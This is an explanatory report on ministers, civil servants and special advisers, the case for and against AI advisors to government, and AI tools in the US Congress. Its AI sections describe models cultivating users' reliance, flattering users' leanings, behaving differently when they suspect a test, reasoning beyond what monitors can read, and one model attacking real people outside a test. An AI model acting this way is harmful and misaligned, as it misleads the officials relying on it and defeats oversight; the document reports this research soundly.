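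The total fell to 8.9 per cent in 2024/25. The Institute for Government warns against concluding that the problem is solved, because recruitment freezes may have left officials with fewer jobs to move to. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports a figure of 6.9 per cent for 2025–26, but this appears to count only people who left the civil service altogether, so it does not show a further fall.

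Neither series counts moves inside a department, such as an official's switch from buses to aviation. The averages are also a poor guide to the people who write submissions, because more than half of civil servants deliver services, for example in prisons, tax offices and jobcentres, and only about 7 per cent work in policy.

Pay explains much of the movement. Romeo told the committee that it was "crazy" that the quickest way to get a pay rise was to change jobs instead of staying and becoming more expert. She also wanted officials to keep some variety in their careers, because it helps recruitment.

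So a minister and the official advising them may both be dilettantes. In the bus example, the official had eight months' experience and the minister might have had five. The department still has its files, and Weber counted knowledge of them as part of an official's advantage. But the files help only if somebody knows that an earlier team tried the same idea in 2014 and where to find the paper explaining why it failed.

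### What turnover does to policy

Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that excessive moves between civil service jobs cost £36 million to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is small compared with the losses on a single failed programme. Sasse and Norris thought the damage to policy was more serious but harder to measure.

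Norris and Robert Adam looked at such damage in *All Change* (2017). In further education, which teaches mainly vocational courses to people over 16, they counted 28 major pieces of legislation since the 1980s and 48 secretaries of state with some responsibility for the subject. No organisation in charge of it had lasted more than a decade. The counts do not show whether ministers eager to make a mark caused the field's problems, because a field that is doing badly also prompts new laws and new ministers.

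Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared Brazilian towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. Where a new party took over, more head teachers and teachers left, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. The loss was modest, but it came from politics rather than anything the schools had done. The new mayors could replace school staff, a power of the sort Northcote and Trevelyan wanted to take away from politicians. The study is therefore more direct evidence for permanent officials than against British reshuffles, which leave officials in place.

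Moving ministers and officials between posts has some benefits. In *Burnham’s first reshuffle should resist a sweeping change of junior ministers*, Durrant warns that a department's work slows while a new minister settles in, but accepts that a prime minister needs to choose people who share his aims. A newcomer can also stop a bad project more easily than the person who announced it. Page and Jenkins thought that officials who change subjects are less likely to become zealots for one policy or to identify with the groups that benefit from it.

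### Special advisers

A minister who knows little about her new department can bring in advisers she trusts. Harold Wilson's government introduced special advisers in 1964, and some of the first were well-known experts, such as the economist Nicholas Kaldor at the Treasury. Crossman, who moved to health and social security in 1968, appointed Brian Abel-Smith, a professor who had studied the costs of the National Health Service.

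John Major's government had between 34 and 38 special advisers at any one time in the 1990s, and Tony Blair's had between 70 and 84, according to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* lists a record 159 on 31 March 2026. That was still only one for every 3,500 civil servants. More than 50 of them worked for the prime minister, and five worked for the work and pensions secretary.

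An adviser who received the bus submission on Thursday evening could call a bus company and two council leaders, and ask the official which options he had left out. She could also predict which MPs would object. But many advisers specialise in the media, and those who work on policy may have to cover a whole department. Advisers are not allowed to manage public money or civil servants. She has learned most of what she knows about the department's files from officials.

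Alan Johnson, a former home secretary, said that ministers trust their special advisers because they are "your personal appointments". Lord O'Neill, a former Treasury minister, described them as "young bright things" who form a bubble around the secretary of state and dream up ideas without always testing them. Both descriptions could fit the same advisers. Advisers who owe their jobs to one minister have good reason to share her aims, so she need not discount their advice for bias, as she might her engineers' figures. But an unbiased adviser who knows no more than she does cannot tell her much. The most useful adviser knows the subject, as Abel-Smith did, or is good at finding people who do.

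Special advisers do nothing for continuity, since they leave with their minister unless another one takes them on.

Special advisers can also make it harder for officials' advice to reach the minister. In a survey of senior public servants in New Zealand that Chris Eichbaum and Richard Shaw reported in 2007, some respondents had known this to happen, though most did not regard ministers' advisers as a threat to the neutrality of the public service.

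An Australian case shows how serious that can be. In October 2001, during an election campaign, ministers said that asylum seekers had thrown their children into the sea, and the defence minister, Peter Reith, released photographs as evidence. The photographs actually showed people in the water after their boat had sunk. Defence officials told Reith's advisers this within days, but the government did not correct the story before the election on 10 November. When a Senate committee investigated, the government refused to let the advisers give evidence, so senators could not ask them who had told the minister what. An official's warning to a political adviser may leave no record that anyone outside government can examine.

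### Putting an objection in writing

Officials have a more formal way to object to spending. If a proposal fails one of the four tests for public money, the permanent secretary, as the department's accounting officer, first tries to resolve the problem with the minister. Peter Riddell, then director of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that "a long period of vigorous argument" follows. If the minister insists, the permanent secretary asks for a ministerial direction (also called a letter of direction), which makes the minister accountable for the decision.

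Wormald's departure led to a ministerial direction. Starmer asked Catherine Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, to approve a larger severance payment than Wormald's contract required. Little (2026) replied in writing on 16 February that the payment was regular and feasible. But she had a possible conflict of interest, since the head of the civil service manages the permanent secretaries, and she could not establish in the time available whether the sum was good value. She therefore asked for a direction and sent copies of her letter to the head of the National Audit Office and the chairs of two parliamentary committees.

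Her letter also said that a prime minister could take into account the public interest in concluding the matter and in avoiding distraction from the work of government. Starmer (2026) gave the direction the same day and cited both considerations in almost the same words. He took the decision openly, but the official had supplied his reasons for it as well as her own objection.

In June 2015 two ministers directed officials to pay £3 million to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable young people. *Ministerial Directions*, a page of examples on the website Civil Servant, notes that officials had repeatedly raised concerns about the charity while the government kept funding it. The charity received the money on 30 July and closed on 5 August. The Institute for Government observed that events seldom vindicate an objection so quickly. In 2021, however, a High Court judge found that the charity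 would probably have survived if unfounded allegations of sexual assault had not led to a police investigation. The officials' doubts could still have been reasonable, because they had to judge the risk on what they knew in June.

The number of ministerial directions is a poor guide to how often officials and ministers disagree. The Institute for Government reports 19 in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Many were for emergency schemes during the pandemic, when officials could not show value for money in the time available but often did not object to the policy.

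Too few directions may be the greater worry. In 2016 the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* found that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers. They had weaker incentives to protect public money than to satisfy the minister they worked for every day. In 2011 the government introduced the feasibility test and a presumption that it would publish directions. Yet its collection, *Ministerial Directions*, contains none from 2011 to 2014, when Universal Credit failed and had to start again.

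A minister can take comfort from an official's silence only if the official would have spoken up about a problem. When permanent secretaries hold back to preserve a working relationship, or have not heard the bad news, she learns nothing from the fact that they have not requested a direction.

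## How an AI advisor differs from a permanent official

A permanent secretary who objects to a minister's plan may sour a working relationship or lose a job. An AI advisor has neither to lose, so a minister might expect franker advice from it. Critics argue that it would nevertheless leave her more dependent than her officials do. The argument rests on five premises:

- The system knows more than its user.
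- The user cannot check its advice cheaply.
- The system, or the company that made it, may have aims that differ from hers.
- Independent second opinions are scarce.
- Refusing the advice is costly.

The minister consults the system for knowledge she lacks. If she cannot check its answer, get anyone else to check it, or reject it without serious consequences, she depends on the system, and that dependence could harm her if its aims differ from hers.

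### Rule by algorithm and gradual disempowerment

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher warned of a state in which algorithms limit how far people can take part in public decisions or understand them. He worried at least as much about opacity as about secrecy, because even if a government published an algorithm in full, people might be unable to follow its reasoning. He adapted the argument from the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. People could resist such systems or try to accommodate them, but Danaher thought neither was likely to succeed without endangering other things they value.

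Danaher wrote about algorithms in public decision-making generally. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to politicians who merely take advice. It describes a future in which politicians formally decide but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the current law is. Parliament can question a human official, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for people to review, or the review may itself need more AI. In the paper's account, this can happen without a seizure of power, because governments adopt the systems for their speed and low cost, and because rival states have them.

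*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that predictions of humanity losing control of its institutions assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection matters less for a minister, who can become dependent on an AI system as soon as it knows more than she does about the document in front of her.

### What the system knows and how to check it

Current AI systems know more than a minister about most subjects, but they do not know every subject well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were right, and their answers usually sounded relevant even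 when they were wrong. A model that could search the statute book would probably do better.

These errors weaken the premise that the system knows more, but they help the minister only if she can find them. She can find many, since a clerk can check in a few minutes whether a cited law exists. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) calls this kind of check functional evaluation, in which people judge a system by its inputs and outputs without having to understand its workings. Nobody fully understands how a human official reaches a view either. If an AI marks the points on which two documents disagree, for instance, someone can read both documents to check.

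Schmitz and Bryson think that such checks will always be feasible as long as governments start from laws that people can read and produce results that people can understand. This is too optimistic about forecasts. If a system predicts that a new benefits computer will take three years, the minister can check every document it used and still not know whether the prediction is right. Omissions are also hard to check, because finding out what a summary of 40 reports left out means reading the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

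### The aims of the system and its maker

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows how an adviser whose only power is to give advice could still gain control. In his mathematical model, the adviser's messages can increase the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If the adviser earns approval for each answer and looks far enough ahead, it does best by cultivating reliance. In one worked example, the best strategy includes cultivating reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. A department that tested the system only in short sessions would therefore miss this behaviour.

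In the model, wiping the system's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage reliance, although it does not restore what the user has already lost. The results are theorems about an idealised adviser, so they show what approval-based rewards could produce, not what any product does.

The best reply to the worry about aims is that officials have aims too, and have a stake in the matters they advise on. An engineer who wants higher flood walls has a stake in the flood budget, whereas an AI company has no obvious interest in whether a village keeps its bus. The company does have a large interest in AI regulation, computer contracts and energy for data centres, and a minister would be wise to get advice on those subjects elsewhere. On other subjects she should worry more about flattery, since a company that wants to keep her as a customer has a reason to please her.

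### Second opinions from other models

A minister can get several opinions by putting one question to AI systems from four companies in a few minutes, whereas a second team of engineers needs weeks. How much the extra answers help her depends on whether the systems make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to one large set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time among the 71 models, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

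Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Buying the best system from each of several suppliers therefore does not solve the problem. Chance is a somewhat strict baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting and would mislead human experts too.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' predictions on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

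√((1 + 2*r*)/3)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, consulting three models instead of one reduces the typical error by only 8 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2, which is about normal for people, the reduction would be 32 per cent. The figure for people comes from earlier research, which may have used different kinds of question. Any group of forecasters will also err in the same direction when something surprising happens.

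Using one AI to grade another's work has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

Officials in one department also share mistakes, and a minister usually hears only the position they have agreed on. An AI advisor may therefore add a good deal to what her officials tell her, even if a second AI adds little to the first. She would do better to seek rival expertise on the AI's advice from a person who has seen different evidence than from another AI.

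### What refusal would cost

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that keeps people in charge of work its rivals have automated will fall behind, and that decision-makers who resist automation will be replaced by others who do not. Schmitz and Bryson add that an AI supplier might go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use a government's need for it as leverage.

These difficulties arise when a minister gives up a system altogether. Refusing a single piece of its advice is easier than refusing an official's, because she does not have to sign a letter of direction or face a colleague whose help she needs next week. She can also change suppliers if several sell something similar.

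But she can refuse freely only while her department employs people who can do the work without AI. The US House of Representatives never rebuilt the committee staff it cut in 1995. A ministry that dismisses its analysts to pay for AI may find that decision just as hard to reverse, and would itself have caused much of its dependence on AI.

### Official and AI on Weber's terms

Weber's official has specialist knowledge of one narrow field, while an AI system has specialist knowledge of almost every field. A junior minister considering a bus grant could ask it about transport economics, company law and public accounting in one sitting, and get further than she would with an official who took over the subject eight months ago.

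Service knowledge is different, because the system has only what somebody gives it. Without the department's files, it has no more information about the £60 million proposal than a well-read outsider. With them, it could find the October draft in which the official dropped the idea of council-run buses, which would reduce the official's advantage over the minister. But officials would normally decide which files to connect, and no system can find a conversation that nobody wrote down.

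With an AI advisor, commercial secrecy partly replaces official secrecy. Suppliers often provide models through an interface that hides how the models work, as Schmitz and Bryson note. A minister can order her officials to produce a file, but she can inspect a supplier's training methods or hidden instructions only if a contract or a law lets her. This fits Weber's view that firms keep secrets better than ministries do. In one respect AI makes advice less secret, because a department can keep a complete record of what a minister asked and what answer she got, while a conversation with an official in the corridor leaves no such record.

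A permanent official can also stay longer than an AI model. Neil Couling ran Universal Credit for a decade, while a supplier can replace a model within months. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a July 2026 incident involving Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. By mid-November, Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.2. Each replacement makes the old model's track record a weaker guide. A department can test a new model on past projects, but the model's training data may include how they ended. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* faced this problem and ran a check on a cleaner set of questions, which left out 154 of the 568.

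Weber's official may object to an order but must then carry it out as if he agreed with it. Published rules for AI behaviour are a loose counterpart to this discipline. One example is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The October 2026 version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. So a company decides where a model's obedience ends, whereas in Britain an Act of Parliament specifies what the civil service code must require of officials.

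Rules also need enforcement. Schmitz and Bryson argue that discipline works on officials because they value their rank, salary and liberty, and cannot simply stop valuing them. Engineers can make a model respond to rewards and penalties, and can remove that response just as easily. The model's good conduct therefore depends on training, which is still unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

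### Questioning a model

A minister can ask an AI advisor the same question 20 times, starting afresh and changing one fact each time. An official asked that often would take offence, remember his earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them. The minister could ask the AI how long the benefits computer system will take, then ask again with twice as many claimants, or with a note saying that the prime minister has already promised a date. If the promise shortens the estimate, she has learned that political pressure affects the answer, which nobody could have tested in this way on the officials who planned Universal Credit.

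A minister should also vary what she tells an AI about her own view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, participants said which way they were leaning before some of them discussed the choice with an AI. The AI framed its advice to favour that leaning. She can allow for this by asking once as a supporter of the plan and once as an opponent.

Repeating a question removes only random variation in the answers. Suppose that 20 answers cluster around three years because the model learned from project plans, which are usually too optimistic. Their agreement is then no evidence that three years is right. She still needs outside evidence to check the answers against, and she cannot punish a model for a false answer.

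A model may also respond differently to a test than to ordinary work. AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model treats a minister's hypothetical questions as a test, its answers may not predict the advice it will give her on a real paper.

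A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These were safety tests, many of which look artificial. A minister who changes two figures in an otherwise real submission gives a model much less reason to suspect a test.

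Rerunning a model in the same situation is a more reliable way to learn how it behaves than asking it to explain itself. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

The reasoning that a model writes down is also becoming a weaker guide to how it reached its answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's report, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A minister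 who reads a model's working may therefore see only part of its reasoning. She learns more by changing the facts and watching whether the answer changes, a test she cannot easily try on a person.

### Responsibility that disappears

Suppose the minister cuts the bus grant on an AI system's advice and two villages lose their only service. She says she followed the analysis, the official says he passed on what the system produced, and the supplier says customers are responsible for how they use it. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement like this an "ethics sink". No one takes responsibility, and people fail to notice because they treat the AI as though it could bear some of it.

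They reject the idea that AI makes such gaps unavoidable. In their view, ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the office around it. They propose three rules:

- Keep clear and fair lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
- Make sure that people can verify the system's output.
- Use AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of laws nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

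The person named as responsible for a decision must also have had real freedom to decide otherwise. Schmitz and Bryson borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. A minister who signs 20 AI-assisted papers in a weekend could easily become one.

British government already has a suitable model in the accounting officer, who must either vouch for spending or ask a minister for a direction. A department could require a named official to vouch for each estimate that an AI helped to produce, and give that official time to check it. Schmitz and Bryson show that such arrangements are possible, but not that governments will choose them. Ministers, officials and suppliers can all find it convenient when nobody is clearly at fault.

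The third rule also addresses a danger in Weber's account of obedience. Officials have different consciences, and some will question an order or report it to outsiders. If a ministry replaces many officials with copies of one AI system, it loses that variety and some of its ability to resist an extreme government.

### Safeguards that a later government can exploit

Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that making AI easier to audit, which seems an obvious answer to most of these problems, can help the wrong people. Before an agency can use AI in legal decisions, it has to set stable criteria, thresholds and exceptions, and keep records to show that it followed them. The criteria and records reveal which decisions will pass review and which ones reviewers will flag. An honest government uses this information to stay within the law, but a later government with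 worse intentions inherits it and can study it from the inside.

Peterson's example is an executive that wants to turn a regulator against its political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the executive would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and give matching reasons, and any of them might leak. In an agency that relies on AI, a few people could revise a case until it passed and have the system write a plausible justification each time.

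In his formal model, legislators first set safeguards, institutions then adopt AI under pressure to modernise, and finally a successor who may be autocratic takes over. Auditing at first deters openly illegal acts, but after that, further auditing combined with more standard criteria can increase the risk, because the system becomes easier to learn. Later democratic governments may also find it hard to reverse the adoption of AI, because their daily work has come to rely on it.

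Peterson does not oppose audits, and he accepts that many kinds of standard procedure have the same weakness. The paper offers a theory and does not measure how often this happens, but it suggests limiting and recording repeated attempts as a safeguard. An outside auditor who could see that officials had submitted a decision 40 times before it passed would have evidence that they had searched for a loophole.

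### Which of Habermas's models AI advice resembles

In theory, AI advice fits the decisionist model, in which politicians choose the ends and experts find the means. Schmitz and Bryson want AI to increase what an office can do, but not to set its goals or choose between contested policies. OpenAI's emphasis on human intent also fits this model.

In practice AI advice tends towards the technocratic model, at least when the user is short of time. A minister who asks for the best use of £100 million for buses gets an answer that depends on how much a trip to hospital counts relative to a trip to work. She did not choose that weighting and may not notice it. Human analysts' figures also contain hidden value judgements, but different analysts advise on buses, schools and floods. If one AI system advises on all three, the same unnoticed preferences could affect decisions across the whole government.

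AI could also make Habermas's pragmatist model more workable, because one obstacle to revising ends and means together is the time it takes. When a teacher points out that a third of her pupils have no computer at home, an AI system can recalculate all the options for school closures within minutes. But someone still has to ask the teacher, and a minister who already has a confident answer from the system may see no reason to.

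## AI analysts in legislatures

Ministers can ask a department full of officials a hard question, whereas a legislator may have one aide who covers health, farming and tax and also answers letters. AI analysis should therefore help the legislator more. If an AI system can analyze a 300-page bill in two minutes, it saves the minister's officials some time, but it gives the legislator an analysis she would otherwise not have.

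But officials can use the same systems, and can run them on files that no legislator has seen. AI also makes bills and amendments easier to write, and someone in the legislature still has to check them. Whether AI narrows or widens the legislature's gap with the executive depends on which of these effects is larger. Most of the evidence so far comes from the US Congress.

### Analysis for less than a dollar

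The staff of Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, built a tool that summarises a bill, lists the procedural questions it raises, recommends floor tactics and drafts a statement of its regulatory impact. Bryan Steil, who chairs the Committee on House Administration, told a hearing in June 2026 that each analysis costs less than a dollar. At that price, the office could analyse all 10,564 bills introduced in the House in 2023 and 2024 for about $10,000, a fraction of one aide's salary.

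Steil called the tool early proof that AI can help members oversee more effectively. He cited its price and functions, but neither shows how often its analyses are right. An aide can check a summary against the bill, but the regulatory statement is harder to check. It depends on facts such as how many firms a rule would cover, and those often come from the agency that would enforce the rule.

Zachary Florman, who handles communications for a California Democrat, built a tool in his spare time although he cannot code. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes how it monitors the websites of the House clerk and the majority leader, alerts users to changes, and summarizes each bill with arguments for and against. It gives page numbers so that users can check its work. It also flags "self-executing" rules, which change a bill automatically when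 the House votes on how to debate it, because members can easily miss such changes. The tool helps members keep up with their own leaders, who control the schedule and have far more staff than they did in the 1970s, but it does little to help members question a department.

The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used AI to write legislation as well as read it. The reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule requires the bill's provisions to affect the budget. The group's "Byrd Bot" sifts through documents and generates text meant to satisfy the rule. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the group used it on a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. A member who knows little about Senate procedure could eventually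 judge the tool by its track record, because the Senate's parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule, but only if a proposal reaches the Senate.

AI can also compile background on a bill for a legislator, a task that would take an aide days. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes a trial in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok to analyse a Senate bill on how the Defense Department buys equipment. The models produced detailed notes, comparisons with earlier reforms and plain-language summaries, and the results were promising. But the trial covered only one bill, and nobody could soon confirm the answers to some of the questions, such as how the reforms might affect deterrence against China.

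The gain may be larger in state legislatures with very few staff. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that state lawmakers use AI to transcribe hearings from YouTube, which lets them follow hundreds of bills across several committees. In Vermont, where most members have no staff of their own, a legislator could use such transcripts to compare what an agency told one committee in January with what it told another in March. Lobbyists use the same transcripts, so the transcripts help legislators less against lobbyists than against officials whose statements used to go unread.

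### What the Research Service tested

The Congressional Research Service is supposed to summarise bills for all members, but it has a backlog of thousands. It gives priority to bills going to the floor, so most of the others wait. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026), the acting Librarian of Congress, named these summaries as the top priority for AI at the Library, which includes the Research Service.

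In June 2026 the director of the Congressional Research Service, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the service had spent two years testing six AI models on summarising about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Legis1, which sells a legislative information service, says the models produced 3,000 summaries, which would mean fewer than 90 passed. If they produced only one per bill, fewer than 30 did.

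The test does not measure the newest models. FedScoop reported in 2024 that the Research Service was already working with five models for bill summaries. The results cover two years, so they include systems that developers have since replaced. FedScoop's account of the hearing does not name the six models. The Research Service plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Legis1 says the comparison will take 12 months, long enough for suppliers to replace most of the models before it ends.

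A low pass rate does not necessarily make AI useless for the work either. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to write a summary, one hour to check an AI draft and *f* hours to repair a faulty one. If a share *p* of the drafts pass, the average time with AI is

1 + (1 − *p*) × *f* hours

With a pass rate of 3 per cent and repairs that take one hour, the total is just under two hours, so AI saves a third of the analyst's time even though nearly every draft fails. If repairs take two and a half hours, the total is about 3.4 hours and the analyst would do better to start from scratch. The pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases, because a draft with one wrong date fails the test just as a wholly misleading one does, but takes much less time to repair.

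How accurate these systems must be is in dispute. Wilson, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, reports that the acting librarian told a March hearing that the Research Service could not risk a single hallucination (a statement that an AI system has made up) or bad citation. Wilson, who works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, answers that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that a platform held to it will go unused.

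A draft summary of a bill with a clear warning may well be better than no summary. But members use the Research Service because they do not have to check what it tells them. If one in ten of the summaries it issued under its own name were wrong, members who could not tell which would have to doubt them all. The warning would therefore have to be prominent enough that nobody mistook the draft for the Service's own work.

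For now, Donfried is using AI more modestly. She told members of the Committee on House Administration that the Research Service had broken the work into steps, and that AI might help with the first step of working out which bills are going to the floor, so that analysts could concentrate on those. The Service also uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyse public comments on proposed regulations. The comment analysis bears directly on the executive, because thousands of comments may contain objections that an agency plays down in its own summary.

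### Bills that take longer to fix than to write

A House member with an idea for a law usually takes it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn it into legal text. Increasingly, aides and outside groups bring the office bills that AI has already written. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials. One person who has advised the office said that fixing such bills takes longer than writing them from scratch would.

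That estimate comes from a single unnamed person. Warren Burke, who heads the office, declined to comment to Politico. In March 2026 he had told Congress that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. He also wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

A finished text can be slower to work with than a rough idea. A lawyer who receives an AI draft still has to ask what the member wants, as Ward Hussey did before drafting tax bills. The lawyer must also find out which clauses reflect somebody's decision and which ones the AI added to fill a gap, and the aide may not know.

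Small errors in these drafts can have large effects. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether money should be provided as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. For someone who pays 20 per cent tax on each extra dollar, a $1,000 deduction is worth $200, while a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000. A draft that defines "state" as one of the 50 states could exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. AI also gets references to existing statutes wrong.

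The office was busy before any of this. According to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, it prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three times as many as members introduced. With the 68 lawyers it had in 2024, that was about 448 bills each over the two years, or nearly one every working day. Each lawyer also prepared an average of about 316 amendments. The office now has 78 lawyers, so the same number of bills would be about 391 each, but that describes the present load only if demand has not changed.

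The lawyers have also become less experienced on average, as the table shows. The last row is the number of lawyers multiplied by their average experience.

| | 2018 | 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 47 | 68 | 73 |
| Average experience, in years | 15.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Combined experience, in years | about 730 | about 775 | about 880 |

Average experience fell by 22 per cent between 2018 and April 2025. (The Next Web gives the same percentage from Burke's 2026 testimony, but measured from a later starting point.) The office was growing, and its combined experience rose by about a fifth. But House members introduced 43 per cent more bills in 2023–24 than in 2017–18, while combined experience rose by only 6 per cent between 2018 and 2024. The experts in each area of law also have to spend time training new lawyers.

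AI is not the main cause of the long-run growth in House bills. The number introduced rose from 6,536 in 2015–16 to 9,709 in 2021–22, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. There is also little sign of a large increase since then. Requests to the office were 72 per cent higher in the first 60 days of the present Congress than in the same period of the previous one, but only 5.7 per cent higher over the first 13 months. The best-supported complaint is therefore that AI drafts take more work. The evidence that AI has greatly increased the number of drafts is much weaker.

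The office has introduced a "formatting only" service for people who bring their own text and do not want legal review. This leaves its lawyers more time for everyone else, but it also lets a member introduce a bill that AI wrote and no lawyer in the office has reviewed. Most bills go no further, but the errors in such a bill are more dangerous if a committee later copies a clause from it into a larger bill that must pass quickly.

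Software can catch some errors. The House has a program, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change existing law. When it cannot place a change with confidence, it returns an error for a person to review instead of guessing. This can catch a wrong statutory reference, but not a bill that creates a tax deduction when the member wanted a credit, because either would be valid law.

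According to The Next Web, Politico found no entirely AI-written bill among those that either chamber had voted on. This is only partly reassuring, because people rarely disclose their use of AI, and one aide said it still feels taboo. One case came to light in June 2026, when the summary of an amendment by Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, turned out to contain the words "Claude responded". Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself, and that "most staff" use AI.

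### Rules, subscriptions and requests for money

By the spring of 2026 the House had conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, and Senate staff could use versions of the first three. The Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) states that the House's AI centre supported recommendations for 15 AI services in the first half of the year, and lists a new class on AI and legislative writing.

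One congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was not sure what Congress permits, except that staff should not put constituents' data into AI. He used Claude to run his office's budget for mail and advertisements and to find a contact at a television programme. These uses are helpful, but they do not help a member question an agency. Crosson and colleagues found that members had already moved staff towards representational work. Offices with those priorities will probably use AI for the same work.

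House spending on AI tools is small but rising. The company POPVOX analysed House expenditure records and found about $71,000 of identifiable spending on these tools in January–March 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. Over five quarters, members' own offices accounted for two thirds of the total and committees, which do most of the questioning of departments, for just over a fifth. Quartz (2026) reported a CNBC count of at least $113,740 in the year to March, nearly 90 per cent of it for ChatGPT. Neither count measures how much staff use AI, because the House is also distributing about 6,000 Copilot licences centrally and some products are free.

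Several bodies asked Congress for more money for fiscal 2027:

| Who asked | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | $5.4 million | An AI platform of its own |
| Congressional Research Service | $1.6 million a year | Five AI specialists and a more specialised model |
| Senate Sergeant at Arms | $2.8 million | AI licences for Senate employees |
| POPVOX Foundation | $2.15 million | A training office for the House, trials at eight support agencies and faster approval of tools |

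The Library wants its own platform so that it can train models on legislative data and use confidential material, which it cannot put into a public chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported that Newlen told appropriators that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress". Wilson opposes custom models that take years to buy, arguing that commercial ones will have overtaken them by the time they arrive. This is a fair point about general ability, but a better commercial model cannot help with a confidential request that the Research Service may not share with it. A commercial model inside a closed system could meet both concerns.

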